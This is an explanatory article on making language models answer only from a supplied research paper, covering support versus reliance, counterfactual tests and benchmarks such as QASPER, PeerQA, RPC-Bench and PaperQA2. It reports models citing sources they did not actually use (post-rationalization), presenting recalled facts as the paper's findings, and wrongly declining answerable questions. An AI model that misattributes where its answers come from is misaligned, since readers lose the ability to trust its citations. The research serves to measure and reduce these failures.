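# Answering questions from a research paper alone: how models are held to the text and how faithfulness is checked

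## What it means to answer only from a paper

Source-restricted answering means answering a question using only the document supplied, and saying so when the document does not contain the answer. People ask this of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when they want to know what a particular text contains. This is difficult because a model can also use what it learned in training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the document is a published research paper, that knowledge may include the paper itself.

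### Four answers to one question

In an invented example, researchers give 120 patients with depression the same drug for eight weeks. The study has a single treatment arm, so nobody takes a placebo. Every patient has a blood test in week two, and for 97 of the 120 (81%), it correctly predicts whether they will have recovered by week eight. The authors conclude that the test "may help" doctors decide when to change a prescription. Another team later runs a larger trial and finds an accuracy of 74%.

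A reader gives a model the paper and asks how accurate the blood test was. Here are four answers the reader might get.

| Answer | How the model arrived at it | Does the paper support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "81%" | Read it in the results | Yes | Yes |
| "81%" | Recalled it from training | Yes | Yes |
| "81%, but 74% in a later trial" | Read the 81%, recalled the 74% | Only the 81% | Yes |
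| "91%" | Misread the text or made it up | No | No |

A source supports a claim when a careful reader could conclude the claim from the source alone. A claim is a single checkable statement taken from a longer answer, so the answer that mentions the later trial contains two. To test for support, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed putting "According to" and the source in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree. "According to the paper, the test was right for 81% of patients" passes, but "According to the paper, a later trial found 74%" fails, even though the 74% figure is true.

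Some claims are hard to classify under this test. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, the source gives the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes), and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. A reader has to add the numbers and know that these three films make up the trilogy. *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with documents and software tools, has a grade between "grounded in the document" and "ungrounded" for answers that hold only with some non-trivial common sense. A single ungrounded claim makes the whole answer ungrounded.

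An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts, wherever those facts come from. Hallucination here means presenting a statement as coming from the source when the source does not support it, even if the statement is true. In everyday use, the word covers any falsehood from a chatbot. Under the definition used here, the 74% is a hallucination if the model presents it as the paper's finding. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, also distinguishes hallucination from factual error, but it counts training data as a source alongside the user's input.

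Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define the difference formally in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. For a reference text R and a claim c, R ⊨ c means that R gives enough evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. A grader checking for support flags an answer unless R ⊨ c for every claim in it. A grader checking for truth flags it only if R ⊨ ¬c for some claim, or if some specific claim is false. Both graders pass "81%" and flag "91%", but they disagree about the 74%, which R neither supports nor contradicts. The difference matters in practice because AI judges, language models that grade another model's answer against a source or a reference answer, now do much of the grading. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for truth, and most of the AI judges they tried agreed better with those labels when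 instructed to check for truth rather than support.

### Why an answer key cannot show reliance

A model may answer "81%" because it read the figure in the paper or because it recalled it. An answer key marks both answers right, and checking them against the paper doesn't distinguish them either, because the paper supports both. They differ in reliance, which is an answer's dependence on the source. If the relevant passage changed, an answer that relied on it would change too.

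A source can support a model's answer even if the model didn't take the answer from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document containing that answer. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer and looked for a passage that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, draw a similar distinction between sources that corroborate an output and sources that contributed to it. The literature uses "faithfulness" for both ideas, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing whether it measures how well the source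 supports the answer or how much the model relied on the source.

Two kinds of test help check whether a model relies on the paper for its answer. In a closed-book test, the experimenter asks the question without the paper. If the model still answers "81%", it could have recalled that figure when it had the paper, but this doesn't prove that it did. A more direct test uses a counterfactual document, which is a copy of the paper with one fact changed so that it supports a different answer. If 97 patients and 81% are changed to 77 patients and 64% throughout the invented paper, the model will answer 64% if it relies on the text and 81% if it relies on recall.

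Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, made this kind of edit to passages retrieved for general-knowledge questions. Across six fairly small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims kept the original value, and the larger models in one family did this more often. An automatic support checker identified these claims no better than chance. They attribute this to models choosing citations that match what they have already written. That is only part of the explanation, because the edited passages no longer contained the recalled value and a better checker should have caught the mismatch. If the paper were unedited, however, even a perfect support checker would pass all of these claims, because the recalled value would match the text.

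Rewarding correct answers also doesn't seem to teach models to rely on their sources. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares three search agents, trained with rewards for final answers that matched a reference, with the models they started from. In twelve comparisons, covering each agent on four datasets, the rate of post-rationalized citations changed clearly in only one, where it rose by 3 points.

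### When the paper has no answer

Suppose a reader asks how many patients stopped taking the drug because of side effects, and the paper gives no number. This is an unanswerable question, one whose answer is not in the supplied paper. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer because the source does not contain enough information. Now suppose the reader asks how much better the drug worked than the placebo, but the study had no placebo group. This is a false-premise question, one that assumes something the paper contradicts or never mentions. A good answer would also point out that there was no placebo group.

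A model can also be wrong to abstain. If it answers "The paper does not give the accuracy" when the paper does, it has made a false claim about the paper. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 39 models the same questions with and without the key fact in the text. For 35 of them, answering when the fact was missing was a markedly more common error than declining to answer when it was present.

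### How a document competes with training

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and picks one with a high score. Training on a large amount of text stores facts in the model's parameters. The paper is supplied later, as input text with the question, and affects the model only through temporary activity in the network. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) describes the same two places where a model holds information. Both affect the token scores. What the model learned in training can't be turned off while it processes a paper, and the instruction "use only this document" is also input text.

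Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this competition between text and memory with false statements about colours. They told a model that the grass was purple, had it complete the sentence "The grass is", and compared its scores for twelve colours. The open model Qwen2.5-7B followed the text in 90% of cases when such claims were worded confidently ("definitely purple"), but in 14% when the same claims were presented as "an unverified rumor".

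Recent large models defer to a document much more readily. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, showed five of them a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, but only 85.1% if it had first given its own answer. The models nearly always followed the document when told to answer only from it, but did so in 6% to 71% of cases when told to use their own knowledge. So a plain instruction does much to keep a model to a one-sentence document, though keeping it to a research paper is harder.

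### The whole paper or selected passages

A user can give the model the whole paper, or a program can use retrieval, which means searching the paper for relevant passages and giving the model only those. The program usually cuts the paper into chunks, turns each chunk and the question into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and gives the model the few chunks whose lists are closest to the question's.

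Similarity to the question is a poor guide for finding evidence when the answer has several parts. Someone who asks whether the invented study shows that the drug works needs the recovery figures and the sentence in the methods about the single arm, which may not share a word with the question. *PeerQA* (2025), a set of questions that peer reviewers asked about papers, averages 3.8 evidence sentences per question, and for 30% of the questions these sentences are not next to each other. An evidence passage is any part of a paper, whether text, table or figure, from which an answer follows. Benchmarks often score the search for such passages by F1, a number from 0 to 100 that combines the share of selected passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages that were selected. A system that marks four sentences, including the only two that matter, scores 67.

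Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured how often retrieval finds only part of the evidence. They searched 609 news articles for questions that needed two to four facts each. The ten best chunks held at least one of the facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. In a smaller trial, they asked about one research paper placed among ten others. All five frontier models did better with the full text of all eleven papers than with retrieved paragraphs. They wrongly declined 13% to 18% of the answerable questions with the full papers, and 24% to 40% with retrieved paragraphs. That trial had only 38 answerable questions, and some of the difficulty came from losing track of which paper a paragraph belonged to, which cannot happen with one paper.

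Giving a model the whole text leaves nothing out, but the added length can itself lower accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded exam problems with irrelevant text up to 30,000 tokens. The small model Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, yet its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. Newer results are more mixed. In *VELD-QA* (2026), a set of questions about long documents, five of nine models did worse when given every page than when given three retrieved pages. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did 2.8 to 4.3 points better with every page, though not as well as with exactly the right pages. This gain was largest on documents of up to 100 pages. The papers in *PeerQA* are short by comparison, averaging 11,723 tokens, so the whole text looks like the safer choice for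 a single paper and a frontier model.

### Tables, PDFs and hedges

Even the full text of a paper may leave out some of its content. *LitTraceQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, looks for evidence in tables, figures, equations and algorithms as well as in prose. Most papers circulate as PDFs, and software has to turn the page back into text in the right order. *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (2026), which aims to improve one such program, describes how figures and tables interrupt the reading order or get mixed into nearby paragraphs. *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction Using The SciEx Framework* (2025) also describes captions and legends that go missing in conversion, and related variables that sit in different tables.

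Some errors in converting a document to text are tiny. In one case from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a program misread a shipping total of $426,370 as $420,370 but copied the amount in words correctly. *ParseBench-2* (2026) lists a dropped "not" and two swapped percentages among its critical errors. If conversion turns 81% into 61%, a model that relies on its input will answer "61%", which is faithful to the text it received but wrong about the paper, and it will score lower than a model that ignored the text and recalled 81%.

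Hedges are easy to lose at a later stage. "The test may help doctors" supports "the authors think the test could be useful" but not "the test helps doctors". Checking answers against a key that contains only numbers won't reveal this change. The purple-grass experiment also suggests that models may follow a text less closely where its wording is cautious, though the experiment didn't test this on real papers.

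The model may also have seen the paper before. *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, a practical guide, assumes that well-known question sets are probably already in the training data and advises teams to write their own. Famous papers may be the worst to test with. Jeripity Venkata's models, after first committing to an answer, kept it more often for popular subjects than for obscure ones.

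### Why exclude outside knowledge, and what it costs

Someone tabulating the results of forty trials needs the 81% this paper reports, even if 74% is nearer the truth. A model that fills a gap in the methods with what such studies usually do can mislead an auditor checking whether the paper's conclusion follows from its own data. The same guide gives other cases where the generally true answer is wrong, such as medical instructions for one patient that depart from the usual guidelines, or a contract that defines a term in its own way.

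Restricting a model to the paper also has drawbacks. Papers leave terms undefined, and a strictly restricted model cannot explain what "HAM-D" means (a standard rating scale for depression) if the paper does not. Papers also contain mistakes, and a model that follows the text will repeat them with an accurate citation. In about a quarter of the test cases in Abbas and colleagues' experiment, their largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave the altered value from the passage, followed by the value from its training and a warning that the source looked wrong. An auditor would welcome that warning, but a strict grader could penalize it as outside content.

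True additions can improve a text, as the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes for summaries. But models' unrequested additions have often been false. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found hallucinations in more than 70% of one-sentence summaries, and most of those were false as well as unsupported. The models were weak by present standards, but a reader who has only the paper still cannot tell a true addition from a false one unless the model marks which parts of its answer come from elsewhere.

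## QASPER: readers' questions, marked evidence and questions the paper cannot answer

*A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) introduced QASPER, a collection of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on natural language processing. Each question comes with at least one human answer and, if the paper contains the answer, the passages that support it. The questions come from readers who wanted to know the answers, whereas in most earlier question sets the person writing the question already knew the answer.

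### How people wrote and answered the questions

The team hired 25 people to write questions and a separate group of 51 to answer them, all regular readers of such papers. The question writers saw only a paper's title and abstract, and wrote questions that these did not answer but the full paper probably would. Some questions could apply to almost any paper ("What datasets do they use?"), but in a sample of 200, two thirds applied only to the paper they were written about.

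Annotators saw the full text, figures and tables, and first decided whether the paper answered the question. If it did, they marked the smallest set of paragraphs, figures or tables that contained the answer, then gave a short answer. *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (McDonald, Tsan and colleagues, 2022) reports 7,993 answers. About 52% are copied from the source paper, 24% are in the annotator's own words, 14% are "yes" or "no", and 10% are "unanswerable".

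The people who wrote the unanswerable questions expected the paper to answer them and were not trying to trick models. One example is "What language are the captions in?", which the annotator could not answer from the paper. A model might guess "English" and be right, but the paper would not support that answer.

Dasigi and colleagues found that 55.5% of answers based on text alone needed evidence from more than one paragraph. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund reused the marked passages to test search methods in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), and found that 43% of the 4,303 questions they kept needed more than one paragraph. A standard keyword search ranked a marked passage first for only 22.7% of those 4,303 questions.

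For 44% of the questions, more than one person gave an answer. These annotators agreed 90% of the time on whether the paper answered the question. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two people who each called a random 10% of questions unanswerable would agree 82% of the time. Dasigi and colleagues also checked 100 questions that had several answers each, and judged 75.8% of the answers correct. At least one answer was correct for 98% of these questions, so they made sure that nearly all the test questions had more than one reference answer.

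Questions about something a paper never mentions are especially hard to label. Suppose someone asks whether the researchers in the invented drug study also scanned the patients' brains, and the paper mentions no scans. Both "no" and "the paper does not say" are reasonable answers. In QASPER, 3% of the answerable cases have the answer "no" and no evidence passage, because the evidence is that the paper never mentions what the question asks about.

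### Answer-F1 and Evidence-F1

Answer-F1 compares the words of a model's answer with those of a reference answer. *GLASS* (2025), a paper on running language models more efficiently, describes the usual steps. A program converts both answers to lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and counts the words they share, C. Precision P is C divided by the length of the model's answer, and recall R is C divided by the length of the reference. The score is 2PR/(P + R), multiplied by 100 here. If a question has several references, the highest score is used.

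Suppose the question about the invented study is "What does the blood test predict?" and the reference is "recovery by week eight".

| Model's answer | Shared words | Precision | Recall | Answer-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "whether patients will have recovered by week eight" | 3 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 50 |
| "recovery by week two" | 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 75 |

A wrong answer can score higher than a correct one if its wording is closer to the reference. *BudgetMem* (2025), which tests a way of storing long documents in compressed form, attributes part of its low scores to wording. Its small 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5 on 102 QASPER questions, and about 18 when given the uncompressed text. For an unanswerable question, the reference is the single word "Unanswerable", so the model gets either 100 or 0.

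Evidence-F1 applies the same formula to passages. Suppose the question is whether the drug works, and the annotator marked the methods paragraph about the single arm and the results paragraph with the recovery figures. A model that picks the results paragraph and two paragraphs from the discussion has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1/2, so it scores 40. A model can score low even when it picks good evidence, because annotators had to prefer text to tables and, between equally good paragraphs, the earlier one. For example, a model that picks a table with the same figures gets no credit for it.

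Evidence-F1 measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer, not whether the model used it to reach the answer, so evidence picked afterwards to justify an answer can score just as well. A model's average answer and evidence scores can also come from success on different questions. Banerjee and colleagues, whose eleven-paper trial used QASPER questions, therefore also use a joint score that credits a model only when both the answer and the cited lines are right.

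### Why a model that never saw the paper was good at abstaining

Dasigi and colleagues trained versions of LED, a small model. One received only the question, and another also received the full text. A third received the full text too, but learned to pick out the evidence paragraphs as well as answer. The table shows their Answer-F1 on the test questions, next to a recent result from *ScholarStack* (2026), which describes an Alibaba system that organizes papers for AI research agents. That result is for the model Qwen3.8-Max on its own, with the whole paper as input.

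| | Copied answers | Own words | Yes/no | Unanswerable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED, question only (2021) | 5.9 | 7.4 | 66.4 | 66.7 | 22.5 |
| LED, full text (2021) | 31.0 | 15.8 | 70.3 | 26.2 | 32.8 |
| LED, full text and evidence training (2021) | 30.0 | 15.0 | 68.9 | 45.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, full text (2026) | 66.0 | 27.0 | 69.5 | 92.0 | 61.5 |
| Human lower bound (2021) | 58.9 | 39.7 | 79.0 | 69.4 | 60.9 |

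On unanswerable questions, the model that never saw a paper scored within 3 points of the human annotators and 40 points above the model with the full text. Without the paper, it could rarely guess the wording of a copied answer, so it probably learned to favor "Unanswerable", which was a common answer in training and one it could reproduce exactly. It probably gave that answer to many answerable questions too, which would fit its score of 5.9 on copied answers. The model with the full text always had material for an answer, and it attempted one for about three quarters of the unanswerable questions.

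A model that always replied "Unanswerable" would score 100 in that column, so the abstention score means little without the rate of wrong abstentions. In 2021, Dasigi and colleagues examined 55 very low-scoring answers from the model with evidence training, all to questions that had a written answer. The most common error, at 34.5%, was wrongly calling the question unanswerable.

It helps to score a model's ability to judge whether a question can be answered separately from its ability to extract the answer. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) does this with two F1 scores. The first counts a wrong abstention as zero, and the second covers only the answerable questions the model attempted. A model that declines too often does badly on the first but may still do well on the second.

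Many studies drop the unanswerable questions. McDonald and colleagues did so in 2022, when their system scored 40.2 and a retrained LED scored 33.0. *Semantic Compression Trees* (2026), which presents a method for indexing documents, excludes 6 unanswerable questions and keeps 173 others. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026), which trains a document's content into a model, excludes them because they would measure abstention rather than whether the model retained the content. That is sensible for its purpose, but as a result a reported QASPER score may not test abstention at all.

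### What a current model scores

Qwen3.8-Max's 61.5 is slightly above the human figure of 60.9, but the comparison favours the model. To estimate human performance, Dasigi and colleagues scored each annotator's answer against the other annotators' answers, so an annotator had one fewer reference to match than a model did. They also expected expert researchers to score higher than their annotators.

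The score on copied answers has more than doubled since 2021. On answers in the annotator's own words, Qwen3.8-Max scores 27.0, while two models from 2021 scored about 29 when given only the marked evidence. The 2021 models had learned QASPER's style of answer, which suggests that the newer model loses more points for its wording than for misunderstanding the paper.

The yes/no score has not improved since 2021 and is only 3 points higher than that of the model that was not given the paper. Part of the reason may be that roughly a fifth of all yes/no answers are "no" because the paper doesn't mention what the question asks about. A model that replied "the paper does not say" would score zero on these questions.

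The score of 92.0 on unanswerable questions is a real improvement, because a model that abstained indiscriminately could not also score 66.0 on copied answers. The full-text model's Evidence-F1 is 60.2, compared with 29.9 for the basic LED in 2021 and 71.6 for the human annotators. When given retrieved passages instead of the whole paper, the same model scores 56.1 on answers and 90.9 on unanswerable questions.

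Some of this could come from memorized training data, since QASPER's papers have been public since 2020 or earlier. *EGT-KG* (2026) gave small models the questions without the text and recorded a mean Answer-F1 of 13.3, so those models had memorized little that helped. A model as large as Qwen3.8-Max could have memorized much more, and the comparison in *ScholarStack* does not include a test without the text.

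### PeerQA: questions from people who had read the paper

QASPER's question writers had read only an abstract, whereas the questions in *PeerQA* come from peer reviewers, the experts who examine a paper before publication. Its creators collected 17,910 sentences ending in a question mark from published reviews and used a language model to rewrite them so that they made sense on their own. After removing rhetorical questions, remarks about layout and faulty rewrites, they had 12,546. They then emailed the papers' authors and asked them to highlight the evidence and write an answer. The final dataset has 579 questions on 208 papers, mostly about machine learning and language technology.

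Authors marked 112 of the questions as unanswerable. Reviewers had asked about the submitted draft, while the authors answered from the published version. An author might have given the reviewer a true answer but never added it to the paper.

Authors are experts on their own papers, but they also know things they never wrote down, so they are not limited to the text when they answer. Of their 336 written answers, 69 have no highlighted evidence. Usually only one author judges each question, so nobody can measure agreement as Dasigi and colleagues did.

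*ScholarStack* tests whether Qwen3.8-Max can identify which of 495 *PeerQA* questions the paper answers. It reports accuracy and F1 scores, which can be used to calculate how often the model declined.

| | Correctly declined (of 112 unanswerable) | Wrongly declined (of 383 answerable) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 71 (63%) | 97 (25%) | 72.1% |
| Ten retrieved passages | 79 (71%) | 141 (37%) | 64.9% |
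| Never declining | 0 | 0 | 77.4% |

Most of the questions are answerable, so a program that never declined would be more accurate than the model. It would also fail on every unanswerable question, so accuracy is a poor summary here. With retrieval, the model correctly declined 8 more unanswerable questions but wrongly declined 44 more answerable ones. Wrong refusals also rose in the smaller trial by Banerjee and colleagues.

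The same model that scored 92.0 on QASPER's unanswerable questions identified only 63% of these. A reviewer who has read a paper closely tends to ask about details related to what it discusses, so the paper often contains a passage that looks like an answer. Some errors may also come from the data. The software that converted the PDFs sometimes lost whole paragraphs, and if the evidence was in one of them, the model was right to decline given the text it received.

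### RPC-Bench and the argument about memory

*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from peer review, but takes its answers from the authors' published replies to reviewers. Language models split the exchanges into comment-response pairs and rewrote each pair as a question and answer. Four annotators then chose between rewrites or wrote their own, and checked that the final version of the paper contained the answer. This produced 15,682 pairs on 1,050 papers, with a test set of 2,787 pairs on 200 papers from 2024. About a quarter of the pairs are claims to mark true or false, and the rest need a written answer.

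Two AI judges rate each written answer for correctness and completeness. The benchmark's "F1-like" score combines the two ratings as F1 combines precision and recall. GPT-5 scored highest at 68.2, with 69.1 for correctness and 67.3 for completeness. Multiplying by a rating for conciseness lowers its score to 37.5, but conciseness does not measure whether the paper supports the answer.

Chen and colleagues instructed the models to rely only on the given paper, but their scores do not measure whether the models did. Because they removed questions that could not be answered from the paper, the benchmark also doesn't test whether models decline to answer when they should. It does reveal cases where a model wrongly denies that the paper contains something. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 said a paper did not include a comparison, but the reference answer gives the figures for it.

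The authors' replies can also cause problems when used as reference answers. One question asks why the team behind RAFT, a method for training models to answer from supplied documents, did not test it on question answering that requires reasoning. The reference answer is that this was outside the paper's scope. GPT-5 said the paper did include such a test, on the HotpotQA question set. If GPT-5 is right, the question has a false premise, and a judge that follows the reference could mark down the better answer.

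The papers and reviews were public before the models were released, so some answers could come from memory. Chen and colleagues argue that memory cannot be the main explanation for the scores, because newer models would then do steadily better, and they do not. GPT-5.2 scored 65.4, below GPT-5's 68.2, and GLM-4.7 scored 53.0, below GLM-4.5's 59.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6 points higher than Sonnet 4, but the newer Gemini and DeepSeek models gained less than one point.

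The argument assumes that newer models have memorized more of these papers, but there is little reason to expect that. The models all date from 2025, so they could all have been trained on the 2024 papers. Suppose each model can answer 30% of the questions from memory and needs the paper for the rest. A newer model that reads the paper slightly less well, or leaves out more detail, would score lower even though it answered just as many questions from memory. Scores could therefore rise and fall between versions whether memory contributed a lot or nothing.

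Several of the measures against memorization are also weaker than they look. Reserving the 2024 papers for the test helps only with models trained before those papers appeared. Rewording the questions and answers makes them harder to recite, but a model can still recall a fact in new words. The selection of papers may make memorization more likely, because Chen and colleagues favoured papers with at least 50 citations, which other texts in the training data are more likely to discuss. Many of the questions plausibly require combining evidence from across a paper, as Chen and colleagues argue, but the papers' authors had already combined that evidence in their public replies.

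Another result in the same study is better evidence that the models use the paper. When GPT-5 received images of the pages instead of text, its score fell from 68.2 to 57.1. The model's memory was the same in both conditions, so at least part of the higher score depended on the input. The images covered only the first 15 pages, which may explain some of the drop, but that would also mean the model had used the later pages when it had the text. The comparison cannot show where the other 57 points came from. A closed-book test would help, but Chen and colleagues do not report one.

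## PaperQA2: retrieving passages first and declining when they are not enough

QASPER, *PeerQA* and *RPC-Bench* supply the paper with the question, but PaperQA2, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, has to find the paper and then decide whether it has found enough to answer. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* and test it on their own question set, LitQA2. The model that writes PaperQA2's answers receives summaries that a language model has written for that particular question, not pages from the papers.

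### From a question to fifteen summaries

In PaperQA2, a language model acts as an agent, meaning it chooses which tool to use next and can go back to an earlier one. Suppose someone asks it how well a blood test in week two predicts recovery from depression, and the invented study of 120 patients is among the published papers.

The agent first writes a few keywords and, optionally, a range of years. Search services such as Semantic Scholar return candidate papers, 12 by default. Software converts the papers to text and splits it into overlapping chunks, typically of about 2,250 tokens. It then keeps the 30 chunks most similar to the question.

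Up to this point PaperQA2 works like most retrieval systems, but its next step is different. A language model reads each of the 30 chunks separately, together with the question, summarizes whatever could help to answer it, and scores the chunk's relevance out of ten. The model is instructed not to answer the question at this stage. Each summary takes 200 to 400 tokens, so fifteen of them fill about as much space as two chunks, and the system can consider far more text than it could pass on in full.

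If a chunk scores eight or more, the agent can also collect papers that cite the chunk's source paper or that the source paper cites. When several source papers have high-scoring chunks, the tool keeps only the collected papers that have citation links to at least a third of those sources.

Finally, a model receives the fifteen best summaries and writes an answer with citations. If the summaries are not enough, it should reply that it cannot answer. The agent can also search again with different words before answering. PaperQA2 used 14.5 papers per LitQA2 question on average, and answering a question cost between $1 and $3.

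### Where outside knowledge can still enter

Retrieval limits what the model reads, but every step that uses a language model also uses what that model learned in training. This does little harm in the search step. A model that remembers the name of a trial can search for it, but the answer still has to come from the papers it finds.

The summaries are a more serious risk. The chunk from the invented study contains the figure of 97 of 120 patients and the remark that the test "may help" doctors. A summary might report that the test "is 81% accurate and helps doctors change prescriptions", or the summarizing model might add the 74% from the later trial, which it learned in training. The model that writes the answer has only the summary, so it cannot detect either change and would repeat the claim and cite the paper. An AI judge that compared the answer with the summaries would also pass it,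 so a check for support has to use the original page.

The summarizing step also attaches details such as the journal's name and how often other papers have cited the source. A paper doesn't contain its own citation count, yet that number could affect which evidence the model relies on. Adding these details is reasonable in a literature search, but an auditor who wants to know only what one paper shows would leave them out.

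The final prompt instructs the model to answer "based on the context" and to cite only that context. It restricts the content of the answer less tightly than the citations. The model is told to leave out "extraneous information", but none of the published prompts explicitly forbids it to use information from its training.

*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a search tool for the life sciences, removes the risk that summaries will reword the evidence inaccurately. Its model reads numbered sentences and returns only the numbers of the relevant ones, and software copies those sentences unchanged. The model can still select the wrong sentences or miss a qualification in the next one. ACL-Verbatim applies the same idea to the answer itself.

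### LitQA2 and the difference between precision and accuracy

LitQA2 has 248 multiple-choice questions, mostly about obscure intermediate findings in recent biology papers. Experts wrote them so that the answer appears in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. They tested drafts on ChatGPT to make sure it could not easily answer them. Each question includes the option "Insufficient information to answer this question", which is the correct choice for a few questions.

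Skarlinski and colleagues report two main scores. Precision is the share of correct answers among the questions the system answered. Accuracy is the share of correct answers among all the questions. If coverage is the share of questions answered, then

accuracy = precision × coverage.

PaperQA2 declined 21.9% of the questions and answered the other 78.1% (its coverage). It got 85.2% of those answers right (its precision). Multiplying coverage by precision gives an accuracy of 66.5%, while the reported accuracy is 66.0%. All the reported figures are averages over three runs. Of the 248 questions, the system declined about 54, got about 165 right and got about 29 wrong.

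Either score can mislead on its own. A system that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 247 would have a precision of 100% and an accuracy of 0.4%. A system that guessed whenever it was unsure would gain accuracy from its correct guesses but lose precision. Accuracy also counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer, even though readers can look for the answer themselves after a refusal and probably won't after a wrong answer.

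The 54 refusals are not evidence of good judgement either, because most LitQA2 questions have an answer, so most of these refusals were missed answers. PaperQA2 declines when its summaries are insufficient, which can happen because the search failed, the right chunk ranked 31st, or a summary left out the key figure.

A better test of whether PaperQA2 declines when it should used a version of the system that looks for contradictions in the literature. Skarlinski and colleagues gave it 42 claims that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported on, and it chose "lack of evidence" for 98% of them. A later section describes experiments that test this more directly by removing the evidence.

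### Were PaperQA2's answers better than people's?

Nine people who had or were working towards a PhD in biology or a related science answered LitQA2 questions. They had about a week, could use any online tool except AI, and were paid more for better scores. Their precision averaged 73.8% and their accuracy 67.7%. The table converts the published scores into outcomes per 100 questions, using the formula above. It includes the 2023 version of PaperQA, which Skarlinski and colleagues also ran on LitQA2.

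| | Precision | Accuracy | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA, 2023 settings | 76.5% | 36.7% | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| PaperQA2 | 85.2% | 66.0% | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Human experts | 73.8% | 67.7% | 68 | 24 | 8 |

PaperQA2 and the experts gave about the same number of right answers, with no statistically significant difference in accuracy. The experts gave about twice as many wrong answers because they attempted questions that PaperQA2 would have declined. For this task, "superhuman" in the paper's title refers to that difference in wrong answers. The two score about the same if wrong answers carry no penalty, but if each wrong answer cancels a right one, PaperQA2 scores 54 and the experts 44. The experts earned bonuses for correct answers and lost nothing for wrong ones, so they had good reason to guess.

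PaperQA2 made no fewer errors per 100 questions than the older version, PaperQA. Nearly all of its gain came from correctly answering questions that PaperQA had declined.

The team developed the system on 147 of the questions and wrote the other 101 after most of the engineering was finished. With GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy was 64.4% on the old questions and 63.7% on the new ones, so they conclude that they had not overfitted the system to its test. However, precision fell from 91.3% to 81.8%, which means about 6 wrong answers per 100 old questions and 14 per 100 new ones. It also fell by 10 to 11 points with the two other models they tried. The new questions may have been harder, but 81.8% is probably the fairer estimate of PaperQA2's precision on unfamiliar questions, and it reduces the lead over the experts from 11 points to 8.

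### Which parts of the system mattered

An ablation tests a system with one part removed or changed. Passing the chunks on directly, without question-specific summaries, clearly lowered accuracy. Accuracy was lower still when GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama 3 70B wrote the summaries. A weak summarizer evidently does more harm than good, which fits the worry that errors in the summaries are invisible later.

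PaperQA2 was more accurate when the agent could repeat steps than when it followed a fixed sequence of search, summary and answer, apparently because it could change its keywords when a search found little. Following citations helped the system find the right paper more often, but the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Summarizing ten chunks worked much better than summarizing one, but summarizing thirty added little more. Changing the PDF software or the chunk size made no significant difference, perhaps because a LitQA2 answer usually needs only one passage.

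PaperQA2 was most accurate when five summaries were passed to the final step and most precise when fifteen were. Skarlinski and colleagues had expected the reverse. They reasoned that more summaries would raise accuracy, because the key fact is more likely to be among them, and lower precision, because irrelevant material distracts the model. One possible explanation is that more material contains more grounds for doubting an answer, so the model declines more often.

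### Does the cited paper support the answer?

LitQA2 also records whether the system cited the paper that the question came from, because a correct multiple-choice answer does not show that the cited paper supports it. PaperQA2 sometimes chose the right option without citing that paper. Skarlinski and colleagues suggest that it had found the fact elsewhere, ruled out the other options, or become confident enough to guess. Even a correct citation could be a post-rationalization, and LitQA2 cannot test for that because it has no altered papers.

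To test support more directly on longer text, Skarlinski and colleagues had PaperQA2 write articles about 240 human genes. Four experts checked 375 statements from these articles and the matching Wikipedia pages, without knowing where each came from. They judged whether each statement was supported, not whether it was true, though they could accept general background that a biology undergraduate would know without support.

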